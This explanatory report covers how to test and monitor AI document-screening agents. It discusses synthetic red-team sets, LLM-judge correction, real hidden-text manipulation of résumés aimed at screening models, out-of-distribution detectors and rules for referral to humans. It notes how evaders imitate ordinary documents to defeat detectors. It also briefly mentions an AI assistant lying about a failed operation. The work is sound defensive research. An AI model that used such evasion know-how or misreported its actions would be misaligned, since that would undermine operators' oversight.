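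Kaur tried to measure how much test prompts differ from real ones. Prompts in two popular benchmarks of harmful requests were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real queries from users of AI chatbots. But most of those users weren't attacking anything, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

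### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. For a screening agent, that ability is catching violations that someone has tried to hide. A set of synthetic documents might instead measure how well the agent recognises one language model's prose style, or how well it handles disguises that nobody uses.

Researchers often don't examine what a good test result proves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly half the benchmarks included synthetic examples to increase their size.

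Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, treats a red-team test as an exam. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance that an agent catches a document depends on the strength of both:

P(caught) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the agent's robustness, β is the document's difficulty, and α is how sharply the document separates strong agents from weak ones. Take α = 1 and two agents with robustness 5 and 6. On 300 documents of difficulty 0, they would miss about two documents and one document respectively, and a tester couldn't tell them apart. On documents of difficulty 5, they would catch 50% and 73%. A clean result on easy documents is weak evidence of robustness, however many of them there are.

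Harder documents take longer to write. The chapter compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind. The large group covers more of what evaders might do, while the experts produce documents that can challenge a strong agent. The chapter recommends setting this balance in writing beforehand, along with a minimum number of documents and a range of difficulty for each category. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial.

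Documents written by a language model bring further problems. Models tend to produce typical examples, so the test may include few of the unusual cases that make an agent fail. Their output is also repetitive, which again makes the effective sample small. And if the agent runs on a model from the same family, the documents may leave out exactly the cases that the agent can't handle, a problem the chapter calls circularity.

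The chapter suggests writing 20 to 50 documents by hand and comparing their difficulty with that of matched synthetic ones. The synthetic set can be easier overall, since a constant difference is simple to correct, but the order of difficulty should be similar, with a correlation above 0.8. This check is sensible but rough, because with 20 pairs an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.92. Estimating difficulty also takes results from several agents, which many operators won't have. The chapter demonstrates the method only on simulated data, and it may work less well on real data. When Gill and colleagues tested generated questions, the models ranked differently than they did on human-written ones, and no constant correction can fix that.

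Kaur suggests that an operator with only one agent can check the test by also giving it to a system known to be bad. If a weak agent would miss at least one document 90% of the time and a good agent only 10% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds that the agent is good rather than weak by 9. If the figures are 90% and 85%, a clean result multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The operator may be able to make a weak agent simply by removing half of the existing agent's instructions.

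### Correcting many automatic judgements with a few human ones

Scoring a test is easy when the agent only clears or flags documents, because the tester knows which ones contain violations. It is harder when the agent writes a report. An audit agent might flag the right invoice for the wrong reason, so someone has to decide whether it found the planted error. Testers often give this job to another language model, which also makes mistakes.

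Prediction-powered inference corrects those mistakes with a small number of human judgements. The automatic judge scores all N runs, a person also scores a random n of them, and the tester adds the average difference to the automatic result:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ Ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − Ŷ_i)

Ŷ_i is the automatic judgement of run i and Y_i is the human judgement, where 1 means a miss and 0 means a catch. The first sum covers all N runs, and the second covers only the n runs that a person scored.

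Suppose the automatic judge scores 10,000 runs and reports a miss rate of 4%. On 200 of them, the human judgements give a rate 3 percentage points higher than the automatic ones. The corrected miss rate is 4% + 3% = 7%. Its 95% interval is approximately

corrected rate ± 1.96 √(σ²_Ŷ / N + σ²_(Y−Ŷ) / n)

where σ²_Ŷ is the variance of the automatic judgements and σ²_(Y−Ŷ) is the variance of the differences. N is so large that the first term hardly matters, and the width depends almost entirely on the 200 human judgements and how often they disagree with the judge:

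| Automatic judgements | Human judgements | Disagreements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 6 misses that the judge scored as catches | 4.6% to 9.4% |
| 100,000 | 200 | the same 6 | 4.6% to 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 24 misses that the judge scored as catches | 5.8% to 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10 in that direction and 4 in the other | 3.3% to 10.7% |
| none | 200 | not applicable | 3.5% to 10.5% |

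Collecting ten times as many automatic judgements does not visibly change the interval, but collecting four times as many human judgements halves it. In the fourth row, the automatic judge disagrees with people so often that using the 200 human judgements alone, as in the last row, would have worked slightly better. A refinement called PPI++ gives the automatic judgements less weight when they are poor.

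*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the basic estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, provided the human-judged cases come from the same population as the rest. If people score only the runs that look doubtful, the estimate can be biased unless the calculation accounts for how those runs were chosen. The intervals above are also approximate because they are based on only six disagreements.

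Comparing two agents is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied a related correction, in which a team measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them for other systems. The judge may be much less accurate on one system's answers than on another's. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler's measure of judge quality (0 for guessing, 1 for perfection) was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In that case study, reusing the error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. An operator who wants to know whether a new agent beats the old one should have people score a sample from each.

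If all 10,000 runs used synthetic documents, 7% is still only an estimate of the miss rate on synthetic documents. The human judgements don't show whether real evasion resembles them.

### Real evasion, where someone has counted it

The study of hireEZ résumés, by researchers at Duke University and elsewhere, is one of the few to count real attempts. Zhang and colleagues combined 83,277 résumés from one hireEZ product, dated July 2024 to November 2025, with 113,405 from employers' application systems, dating back to 2019. The visual rules in their cheaper detector looked for tiny type, text close to the colour of its background, areas with almost no contrast, and text that left almost no ink on the page. The detector flagged 1.19% of the résumés from the hireEZ product and 0.91% of those from employers' systems.

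Kingery's account for Duke gives the figure as "at least 1%", which is slightly too strong for the whole collection. "About 1%" is a fair summary. The researchers estimated from hand checks that 86% of the detector's flags were correct, so about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés would be genuine cases of manipulation, or 0.9% of the total. Any manipulation that the detector missed would raise the figure by an unknown amount. Among the 62,029 newer résumés that both hireEZ detectors processed, the hand checks imply a rate of about 1.2%.

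The composition of these attempts may be more useful to a tester than their number. Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one contained only concealed professional content, although Kingery describes the attempts as hidden instructions. Applicants were already hiding such content in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, presumably to fool keyword searches. Among the minority that addressed the AI, about 60% combined several techniques and 28% made a plain request such as "Hire Me". The researchers found none of the near-gibberish strings that academic attackers produce by optimising text against a model. A test set containing only hidden commands, like the one Indeed's researchers built, would cover less than a tenth of what these applicants did.

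The detectors searched only for hidden text, so they could not catch an invented job in ordinary black type or visible wording chosen to get a better result from the screening model. The cheaper detector sent hidden text to its language model only if the text triggered at least one of its visual rules. The more expensive detector often timed out on résumés of more than 20 pages, and the comparison between the two detectors excluded every résumé that either one failed to process. The detectors may have found no optimised gibberish partly because the language model misclassified some of it as a formatting accident. Most importantly, the count includes only the attempts that these detectors caught. A tester can use those attempts as a list of what the test must include, but shouldn't treat them as a representative sample of evasion.

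### What a fixed test can still do

Attackers who adapt to a defence generally do better against it than a fixed test set suggests, so a clean result gives an operator only limited reassurance. A fixed test also has other uses, which depend much less on whether its documents are representative.

Synthetic documents are useful for finding known weaknesses. If the agent clears a résumé with a hidden list of skills, it has that weakness, regardless of how many real applicants would exploit it, and the operator can try to fix it. Many evaders are also unsophisticated. Zhang and colleagues expect more skilled attacks in future but argue that detectors built for simple, readable attacks remain valuable because applicants actually send those.

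A fixed test can also catch regressions, which are failures caused by a change to the system. Operators replace the underlying model, edit the instructions and update the software that extracts text, and any of these changes can break something. Testers can compare results directly by running the same documents before and after the change. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly argues for keeping a bank of test items of known difficulty that testers can reuse on each new system.

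A small test of this kind can catch serious damage. Suppose an update makes the agent miss 10% of a family of documents that it used to catch every time. Testing 30 independent documents from that family would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss. If the update makes the agent miss only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the operator would need about 300 documents to raise it to 95%.

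## How can an agent tell that a document is unlike what it knows?

Software calculates an out-of-distribution (OOD) score by measuring some property of the documents in the reference set and comparing a new document with them. The five common families of score differ mainly in the property they measure.

Researchers usually grade a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar document scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a score that always ranks the unfamiliar document higher gives 100%.

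### Choosing the reference set

The training distribution of a small classifier is easy to identify because its developers have the examples it was trained on. For an agent built on a language model, "training distribution" could refer to either of two collections. The first is the pretraining text, drawn from much of the web, which the model learned to predict. The second is the far smaller post-training collection, from which it learned to follow instructions and, if it is a guard model, to tell safe text from unsafe.

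Pretraining data would be a poor basis for judging whether a document is unfamiliar, even if developers published it, because almost nothing an applicant or accountant writes would count as new. A model may also have processed similar text without learning to judge it. Feng and colleagues accept that their test conversations are not new relative to the pretraining data, but argue that a guard model learns what is acceptable in post-training. Their results fit this argument, since their guard models missed nearly all violations of several kinds that were absent from the post-training data.

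An operator who buys an agent usually can't see the post-training data either, but can inspect and change a reference set, such as last year's résumés for the same kinds of job.

Small changes to a detector's reference set can greatly change what it flags. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and gave them to a guard model combined with an OOD detector, which together flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, the combination flagged 7.6%. This repair is easy, but it also makes Swahili familiar to the detector, and the researchers had no Swahili violations to test whether the detector would now miss them.

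Evasive documents can also get into the reference set. If about 1% of last year's résumés contain hidden text, as the hireEZ study suggests, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 such résumés. Similar résumés could then score as normal.

### Highest class probability

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

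p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a sign of familiarity. Written as an OOD score, this is

S(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

If the logits are 4 for "harmless" and 1 for "violation", the probabilities are 95% and 5%, and the OOD score is 0.05. The method takes almost no extra computation because the agent has already computed the probabilities. It works to the extent that classifiers give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they usually do.

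However, the probabilities can be misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the AUROC was still 90%. An operator should therefore compare a document's score with those of the reference documents.

A classifier can become more confident as documents get stranger, partly because it uses the exponential function to convert logits, its raw scores for each class, into probabilities. If two logits double from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, the top probability rises from 95% to 99.8%. A document can have large logits because it contains an extreme amount of some feature that the classifier relies on, and that extreme amount may be what makes the document unlike the reference set.

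Material that is only slightly unfamiliar is also hard to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then tried to detect words from blogs by the lower probabilities the model gave its labels. The AUROC was only 61%.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted a document of N tokens:

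PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict whole safe conversations, so that its perplexity would be low on similar text. They then used its average perplexity per token as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. A perplexity of 12 means that the model did about as badly as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens each time.

This score doesn't depend on the agent's categories, and it responds to unusual wording throughout a document. It worked well on extremely flattering replies because many of their tokens were hard to predict. But the model could easily predict most of a résumé that repeated one sentence fifty times, even though it would be unlike any normal résumé. An ordinary list of names and reference numbers, on the other hand, would probably have high perplexity.

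### Mahalanobis distance

As a model processes a document, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's activations lie from those of familiar inputs. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

1. Run the reference documents through the model and record the activations f(x) from a late stage of processing.
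2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
3. For each new document, calculate the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Lee and colleagues calculated a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then used the squared distance to the nearest class. Feng and colleagues used a single mean for all safe conversations.

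The term Σ⁻¹ rescales the activations by their usual spread. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, both with a mean of 0, and that their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The formula becomes

D = √( (x₁/1)² + (x₂/0.1)² )

| Point | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | √(2² + 0²) = 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | √(0² + 5²) = 5 |

The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but reference documents often differ from the mean by about 2 on the first feature and hardly ever by 0.5 on the second.

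Lee and colleagues found that this distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than either ordinary distance or the highest class probability. They argue that a classifier's final output is fitted closely to its labels, while its activations retain more information about the input. Activations from earlier stages were often more useful than those from the last, so the researchers combined activations from several stages.

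The formula does not account for which features matter, though. If the second feature in the example recorded a quirk of punctuation, a harmless résumé from an unusual word processor would score 5, while an evasive one at (2, 0) would look fairly ordinary.

Adding features makes a document that is unusual on only one of them harder to detect. With 1,024 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance of an ordinary document averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a document is five standard deviations out on one feature and ordinary on the rest, its squared distance would average only about 24 more, which is well within the normal variation.

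Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features in image models impair the detection of unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the combinations that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

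### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that developers have trained for the same job, for instance from different random starting points. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar documents. On unfamiliar documents there is less to make them agree, so disagreement may be a sign of novelty. One way to measure it is

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

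H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Suppose two guard models put the chance of a violation at 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models had put the chance at 0.5, the disagreement would be zero. The highest class probability of the average is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a borderline document from one on which the models disagree.

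Feng and colleagues used a simpler score, the highest probability of "unsafe" from any of five guard models. The five models' outputs were so similar that the ensemble behaved much like a single model. This is the main practical weakness of ensembles, since models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues also object in principle that as familiar training data grows, the models should converge on the same solution and therefore agree about unfamiliar inputs too. They demonstrated this with a related method, which represents uncertainty about a model's internal parameters. Their classifier, which sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they gave it more training data.

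### Asking the model how sure it is

The last method is to ask. If c(x) is the certainty that a language model reports on a scale of 0 to 100, the OOD score is

S(x) = 100 − c(x)

The answers can be erratic. Feng and colleagues also asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how well conversations complied with a written set of principles, and a few ordinary, safe conversations got low ratings. Even a few such ratings can cause an operator to miss violations. Suppose 1% of safe conversations are rated 10 or less. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe conversations would have to flag only ratings of 10 or less, so a violation rated 15 would pass.

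A model can also report high certainty about an unfamiliar document. Because it has to read the document before answering, an evader could include text meant to raise that certainty.

### One odd paragraph in a long document

Averaging perplexity over a whole text hides short anomalies. Feng and colleagues found this in conversations where an AI assistant lied about a failed operation. Only a few tokens were unusual, so they barely changed the conversation's average perplexity.

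Consider a contract of 5,000 tokens with one odd clause of 100 tokens. Say that the average value of −log p, the quantity that perplexity averages, is 2.5 for the ordinary text and 6.0 for the clause. The average for the whole contract is

(4,900 × 2.5 + 100 × 6.0) / 5,000 = 2.57

The clause has raised the contract's perplexity from 12.2 to 13.1. If ordinary contracts have perplexities between about 9 and 16 (an average negative log-probability per token of 2.2 to 2.8), the score gives no reason to look at this one.

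The operator could instead divide the contract into 50 passages of 100 tokens, score each, and keep the highest score. Scores vary more for short passages than for whole contracts, but even if ordinary passages range from 1.5 to 3.5, a passage at 6.0 stands out. The reviewer also learns which passage to check.

Checking each passage separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If 1% of ordinary passages exceed the threshold and the passages are independent, then 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, of ordinary 50-passage contracts would contain at least one that does. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that only about one ordinary passage in 5,000 exceeds. An easier method is to find the highest-scoring passage in each reference contract and set the threshold from those maximums, which also avoids assuming that passages are independent. Long documents should have their own threshold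 because they have more passages.

Scoring by passage can also miss a violation that depends on context, such as a payment date on page 2 that contradicts a delivery date on page 30. An evader who knows about the method can spread unusual wording thinly over many passages. An operator could score both the individual passages and the whole document, because a document that is slightly odd throughout may stand out only in the overall average.

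### Learning from acceptable text alone

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, describe an OOD score for AI prompts and responses that requires no harmful examples. Developers who catalogue harmful text are always behind the people inventing new attacks, so the researchers model acceptable text instead and treat large departures from it as potential threats. Their method has five steps:

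1. Collect acceptable text. They used about 40,000 examples from three public collections of instructions and answers.
2. Run each text through three encoders, which are models that turn text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This list is called an embedding.
3. Around each reference embedding, draw a ball just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. The balls are small where examples are plentiful and large where they are sparse.
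4. For each new text, calculate four features from each encoder, making twelve in all.
5. Fit a statistical model to the twelve features of acceptable texts, and score a new text by how improbable its own features are.

The four features describe how well the new text fits in among the reference texts:

- Precision is 1 if the new text falls inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
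- Recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the new text's own ball, which reaches to its kth nearest neighbour among the other new texts.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

If T(x) is the list of twelve features and p̂ is the probability density that the statistical model assigns to it, the score is

S(x) = −log p̂(T(x))

which the researchers then rescale to lie between 0 and 1. They tried two statistical models. One adds together several bell curves, and the other draws a boundary around most of the acceptable examples. They also split the reference set in half and measured one half against the other, so that no text counted as its own neighbour.

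Counting neighbours has an advantage over a single Mahalanobis distance, which works best when acceptable text forms one cluster. Real collections often have several, such as nurses' résumés and engineers' résumés, and a document halfway between two clusters could be close to the overall mean but far from every actual résumé. The disadvantage is that recall and coverage, as the paper defines them, depend on which other new texts are in the batch, so the same document could get a different score in a different batch.

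The method also relies on harmful text being atypical. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from natural language to work. That may be true of many jailbreaks, but it isn't true of the skill lists hidden in the hireEZ résumés.

The researchers used a collection of paired AI responses, treating the responses people preferred as acceptable and the rejected ones as harmful. Many of the preferred responses contained profanity, and the two responses in a pair could differ by a single word. No method they tested did much better than chance. Nearly every method worked when the reference set consisted of mathematics problems and the unfamiliar texts were about subjects such as cooking. The researchers conclude that the approach needs a carefully chosen reference set, and they suggest passing cases near the boundary to a system that can reason about intent.

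### Probable text can still be unfamiliar

Li and colleagues note that generative models, which learn the probability of whole inputs, sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. An agent that models ordinary documents as accurately as possible and flags improbable ones may therefore miss some unfamiliar documents. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) is an early and well-known paper on this problem.

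Part of the explanation is that the most probable document can be atypical. With the 1,024 independent features from earlier, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the most probable point is the mean. Yet nearly all ordinary documents lie about 32 units from it (the square root of 1,024), because each differs from the mean a little on many features. Ganguly and colleagues found the same pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts, which formed a hollow shell around their average. A document exactly at the mean would be extremely unusual but get the highest possible likelihood, and the résumé that repeats one sentence is a similar case.

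One remedy is to flag documents whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. Li and colleagues reply that "typical" has several definitions, which can lead to very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

Their deeper objection is that the probability of a document under a model of familiar text doesn't settle where it came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document x is unfamiliar are proportional to

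p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the reference set estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Familiar points follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar points follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar points ranks new points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks points by how far right they are, which gives an AUROC of 92%.

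Real image features gave a similar result. As the researchers gradually simplified the measured covariance matrix, until the score amounted to ordinary distance, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite, so the advantage of Mahalanobis distance must depend on the model and the data.

In the example of points on a line, however, the wrong model scores higher only because the unfamiliar points happen to be on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 8%, while the accurate model's would still be 86%. An operator who doesn't know what form the next evasion will take therefore has a good reason to prefer the accurate model, even though for each particular kind of evasion, some other score would do better.

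### When is detection learnable at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any method could be guaranteed to work. In their main definition, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, satisfies

expected error − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows

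The bound has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. If any combination is allowed, no algorithm can meet this standard. Where familiar and unfamiliar documents overlap, even the best rule makes some errors, and finding that rule requires information about unfamiliar documents that the algorithm never receives.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. Suppose a reference set contains thousands of résumés from nurses and teachers but none from school nurses. An agent can't tell from this set whether school nurses are rare but ordinary applicants or whether every such résumé is fabricated. Adding more résumés may close this gap, but there will be others. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also identify conditions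 under which detection can be learned, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, but they first strengthen one of the negative results. They prove that the absence of overlap alone isn't enough even under a weaker standard, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case with no fixed limit.

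Detection becomes learnable under this weaker standard if there is a gap between the two kinds of data. Suppose every unfamiliar document is more than τ away from every ordinary one. The detector can then accept any document within τ of a reference document and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar document, and its false positives will become rarer as the reference set grows. If the ordinary documents also occupy a region of limited size, the operator can calculate in advance how many reference documents are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for cases where there is no gap but the probability density of either kind of data changes smoothly.

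They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and popular benchmarks have such helpful properties. This is plausible for honest documents that are new, such as a contract for a new type of transaction, which may be far from all the old ones. It is less plausible for evasion, because an evader who imitates ordinary documents is trying to close the gap that the guarantee requires. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. Dividing a region into cells a tenth of its width takes 10 cells with one feature and 10 billion with ten features.

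### Features learned for another purpose

An agent's activations may not preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar documents, even if the two are easy to distinguish in principle. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its activations could be used to detect that pictures of dogs were unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in almost the same way.

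To find out how much of the problem a better formula could solve, the researchers gave a simple linear classifier labelled activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. On a difficult collection, it still couldn't separate the two completely. Even with the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale image data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. A more flexible classifier might have done better, but the test shows that a larger model doesn't eliminate the problem.

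Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. When they plotted a guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Extremely flattering conversations lay along it too, even though the training data contained no examples of that failure.

One response is to take activations from a general-purpose model instead of the screening agent. Ganguly and colleagues favour this, citing earlier work in which training for a specific task broke up the clusters that made unfamiliar text easy to spot. But Feng and colleagues found that activations from the guard model worked better than those from a pretrained model. The two teams were trying to detect different things, so an operator would have to test both options on its own documents.

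The most natural solution, according to Li and colleagues, is a classifier with an extra category for "anything else". They trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice. If an operator used synthetic evasion documents as the examples, the agent would probably get better at detecting similar evasions, but it might still treat a new kind as an ordinary document.

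## When should a document be sent to a human?

Reviewing a document takes staff time, but clearing one that contains a violation can do far more damage. An operator who can roughly estimate the time and the damage can work out which documents are worth sending to a reviewer.

### The cost rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer instead of risking a mistake. The same reasoning applies to screening. Let p be the probability that a document contains a violation, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. Clearing the document has an expected cost of p × M. Referring it costs R, assuming the reviewer then makes the right decision. The operator should therefore refer the document when

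p × M > R, which is the same as p > R / M

If missing a harmful document is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, the agent should refer every document with more than a 0.1% probability of being harmful. This includes a document that is 99.5% likely to be harmless, because clearing it without review is as bad, on average, as doing five reviews.

Some agents can also reject a document without asking anyone. If F is the cost of wrongly rejecting a harmless document, rejection has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and referral is the cheapest of the three options when

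R / M < p < 1 − R / F

With M at 1,000 reviews and F at 50, the agent should refer everything between 0.1% and 98%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's version of the rule, in which both kinds of error are equally bad. If an error counts as 1 and a review as 0.2, the system decides alone below 20% and above 80%. The paper also points out that the system only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. For example, an agent that estimates 88% when the true probability is 96% makes the same decision under either pair of thresholds.

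Real reviewers make mistakes, which weakens the case for referral a little. If a reviewer catches only a share r of the violations, the threshold rises to R / (r × M). At r = 80% it would be 0.125%, which is still very low. (This leaves out the cost of harmless documents that the reviewer wrongly rejects.)

Errors in p can do more harm. The rule assumes that p is calibrated, so that about one in 1,000 of the documents given a probability of 0.1% contains a violation. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. Checking calibration at such a low threshold is also a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the documents scored below 0.1% contains a violation,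 the operator would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no violations, by the rule of three.

### Why unfamiliar documents need their own trigger

An agent can pass this check and still misjudge kinds of document that weren't in the sample. Suppose it estimates a 0.01% chance of a violation in a new type of contract, when 2% of such contracts contain one. Based on that estimate, the expected cost of clearing the contract is a tenth of the cost of a review, so the cost rule clears it. The actual expected cost is that of 20 reviews.

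*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the model can't determine the right answer from the information it has, and where more training examples may not help. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike anything in the training data. These can come from gaps in the training set, gradual change in the data, faults such as a broken sensor, or someone trying to mislead the model.

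The cost rule handles ambiguous documents well, because a borderline clause should get a middling probability. It is unreliable for unfamiliar documents, because an agent can be confidently wrong about them. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) scores don't depend on the agent's probabilities.

The simplest way to use a detector of unfamiliar documents is as a filter that checks each document before the agent's verdict counts. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. An operator can add it to any existing agent, and the reason for each referral is clear. But the filter has no information about where the agent goes wrong, so it will also refer unfamiliar documents that the agent would have judged correctly. It can't detect ambiguity either, so an operator also needs a threshold on the agent's own probability.

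The operator can still use the cost rule to decide whether to keep the filter, by applying it to the extra referrals as a group. The filter is worth keeping if the fraction of those referrals that contain violations is greater than R / M. The operator gets the fraction from review results, so the calculation doesn't rely on the agent's probabilities.

### Setting the threshold on an OOD score

An OOD score has no natural unit. Feng and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distances that were typically between 50 and 100, but an operator can't tell whether a distance of 80 is unusual without comparing it with the distances of ordinary documents.

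Operators usually set the threshold by quantile, as with a guard model's score, so that only 1% of a calibration set of harmless documents score higher. The calibration set should exclude documents used to build the score, because a detector usually scores the documents it was fitted to as more familiar than new ones of the same kind.

A quantile from a small calibration set can produce more false referrals than intended. For example, an operator with 100 harmless calibration documents who wants a 1% false referral rate might refer any document whose score is matched or exceeded by at most one of them. A new harmless document is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and this rule refers it if it comes first or second, so the false referral rate is 2/101, or about 2%.

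A conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new document as well:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration documents, and this p is unrelated to the probability of a violation in the cost rule. A small p means that few ordinary documents are as unusual as the new one. With 999 calibration documents and a 1% limit, the operator refers a document when (1 + k) / 1,000 is at most 0.01, that is, when at most 9 calibration documents score as high as the new one. Since p is never smaller than 1 / (n + 1), an operator with fewer than 99 calibration documents could never refer anything at a 1% limit.

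The method works with any score, however complicated the model behind it. If a new harmless document is exchangeable with the calibration documents, the chance of referring it is guaranteed to be at most 1% (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). Exchangeable means that every ordering of the documents is equally likely, as it would be if they all came independently from the same source.

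The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator has only one, and that it may be unlucky. With 999 documents, the true false referral rate would usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it would exceed 1% for nearly half of all calibration sets. To be 95% confident of staying below 1%, an operator would have to refer a document only when at most 4 calibration documents score as high. That halves the average false referral rate, but the trigger would also catch fewer of the documents it is meant to catch.

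Bates and colleagues also study limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of referred documents that are ordinary. Such a limit suits a bank that wants most of its fraud alerts to be real, but it would suit few screening agents. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the operator should accept up to 999 false referrals for each violation caught. With 100,000 documents to screen, 999 calibration documents and a 10% limit on false discoveries, Bates and colleagues' procedure would refer either no documents or at least 1,000. It could therefore easily miss a small number of evasions, however unusual they looked.

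### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't limit how many evasive documents the trigger misses, because Bates and colleagues' formula uses only ordinary documents and can't predict how evasive ones will score. If an operator replaced the OOD score with a random number, the trigger would still refer only 1% of harmless documents, as guaranteed, but it would also catch only 1% of evasive ones. A better score should catch more, but an evader who imitates ordinary documents closely enough can push the catch rate back towards 1%.

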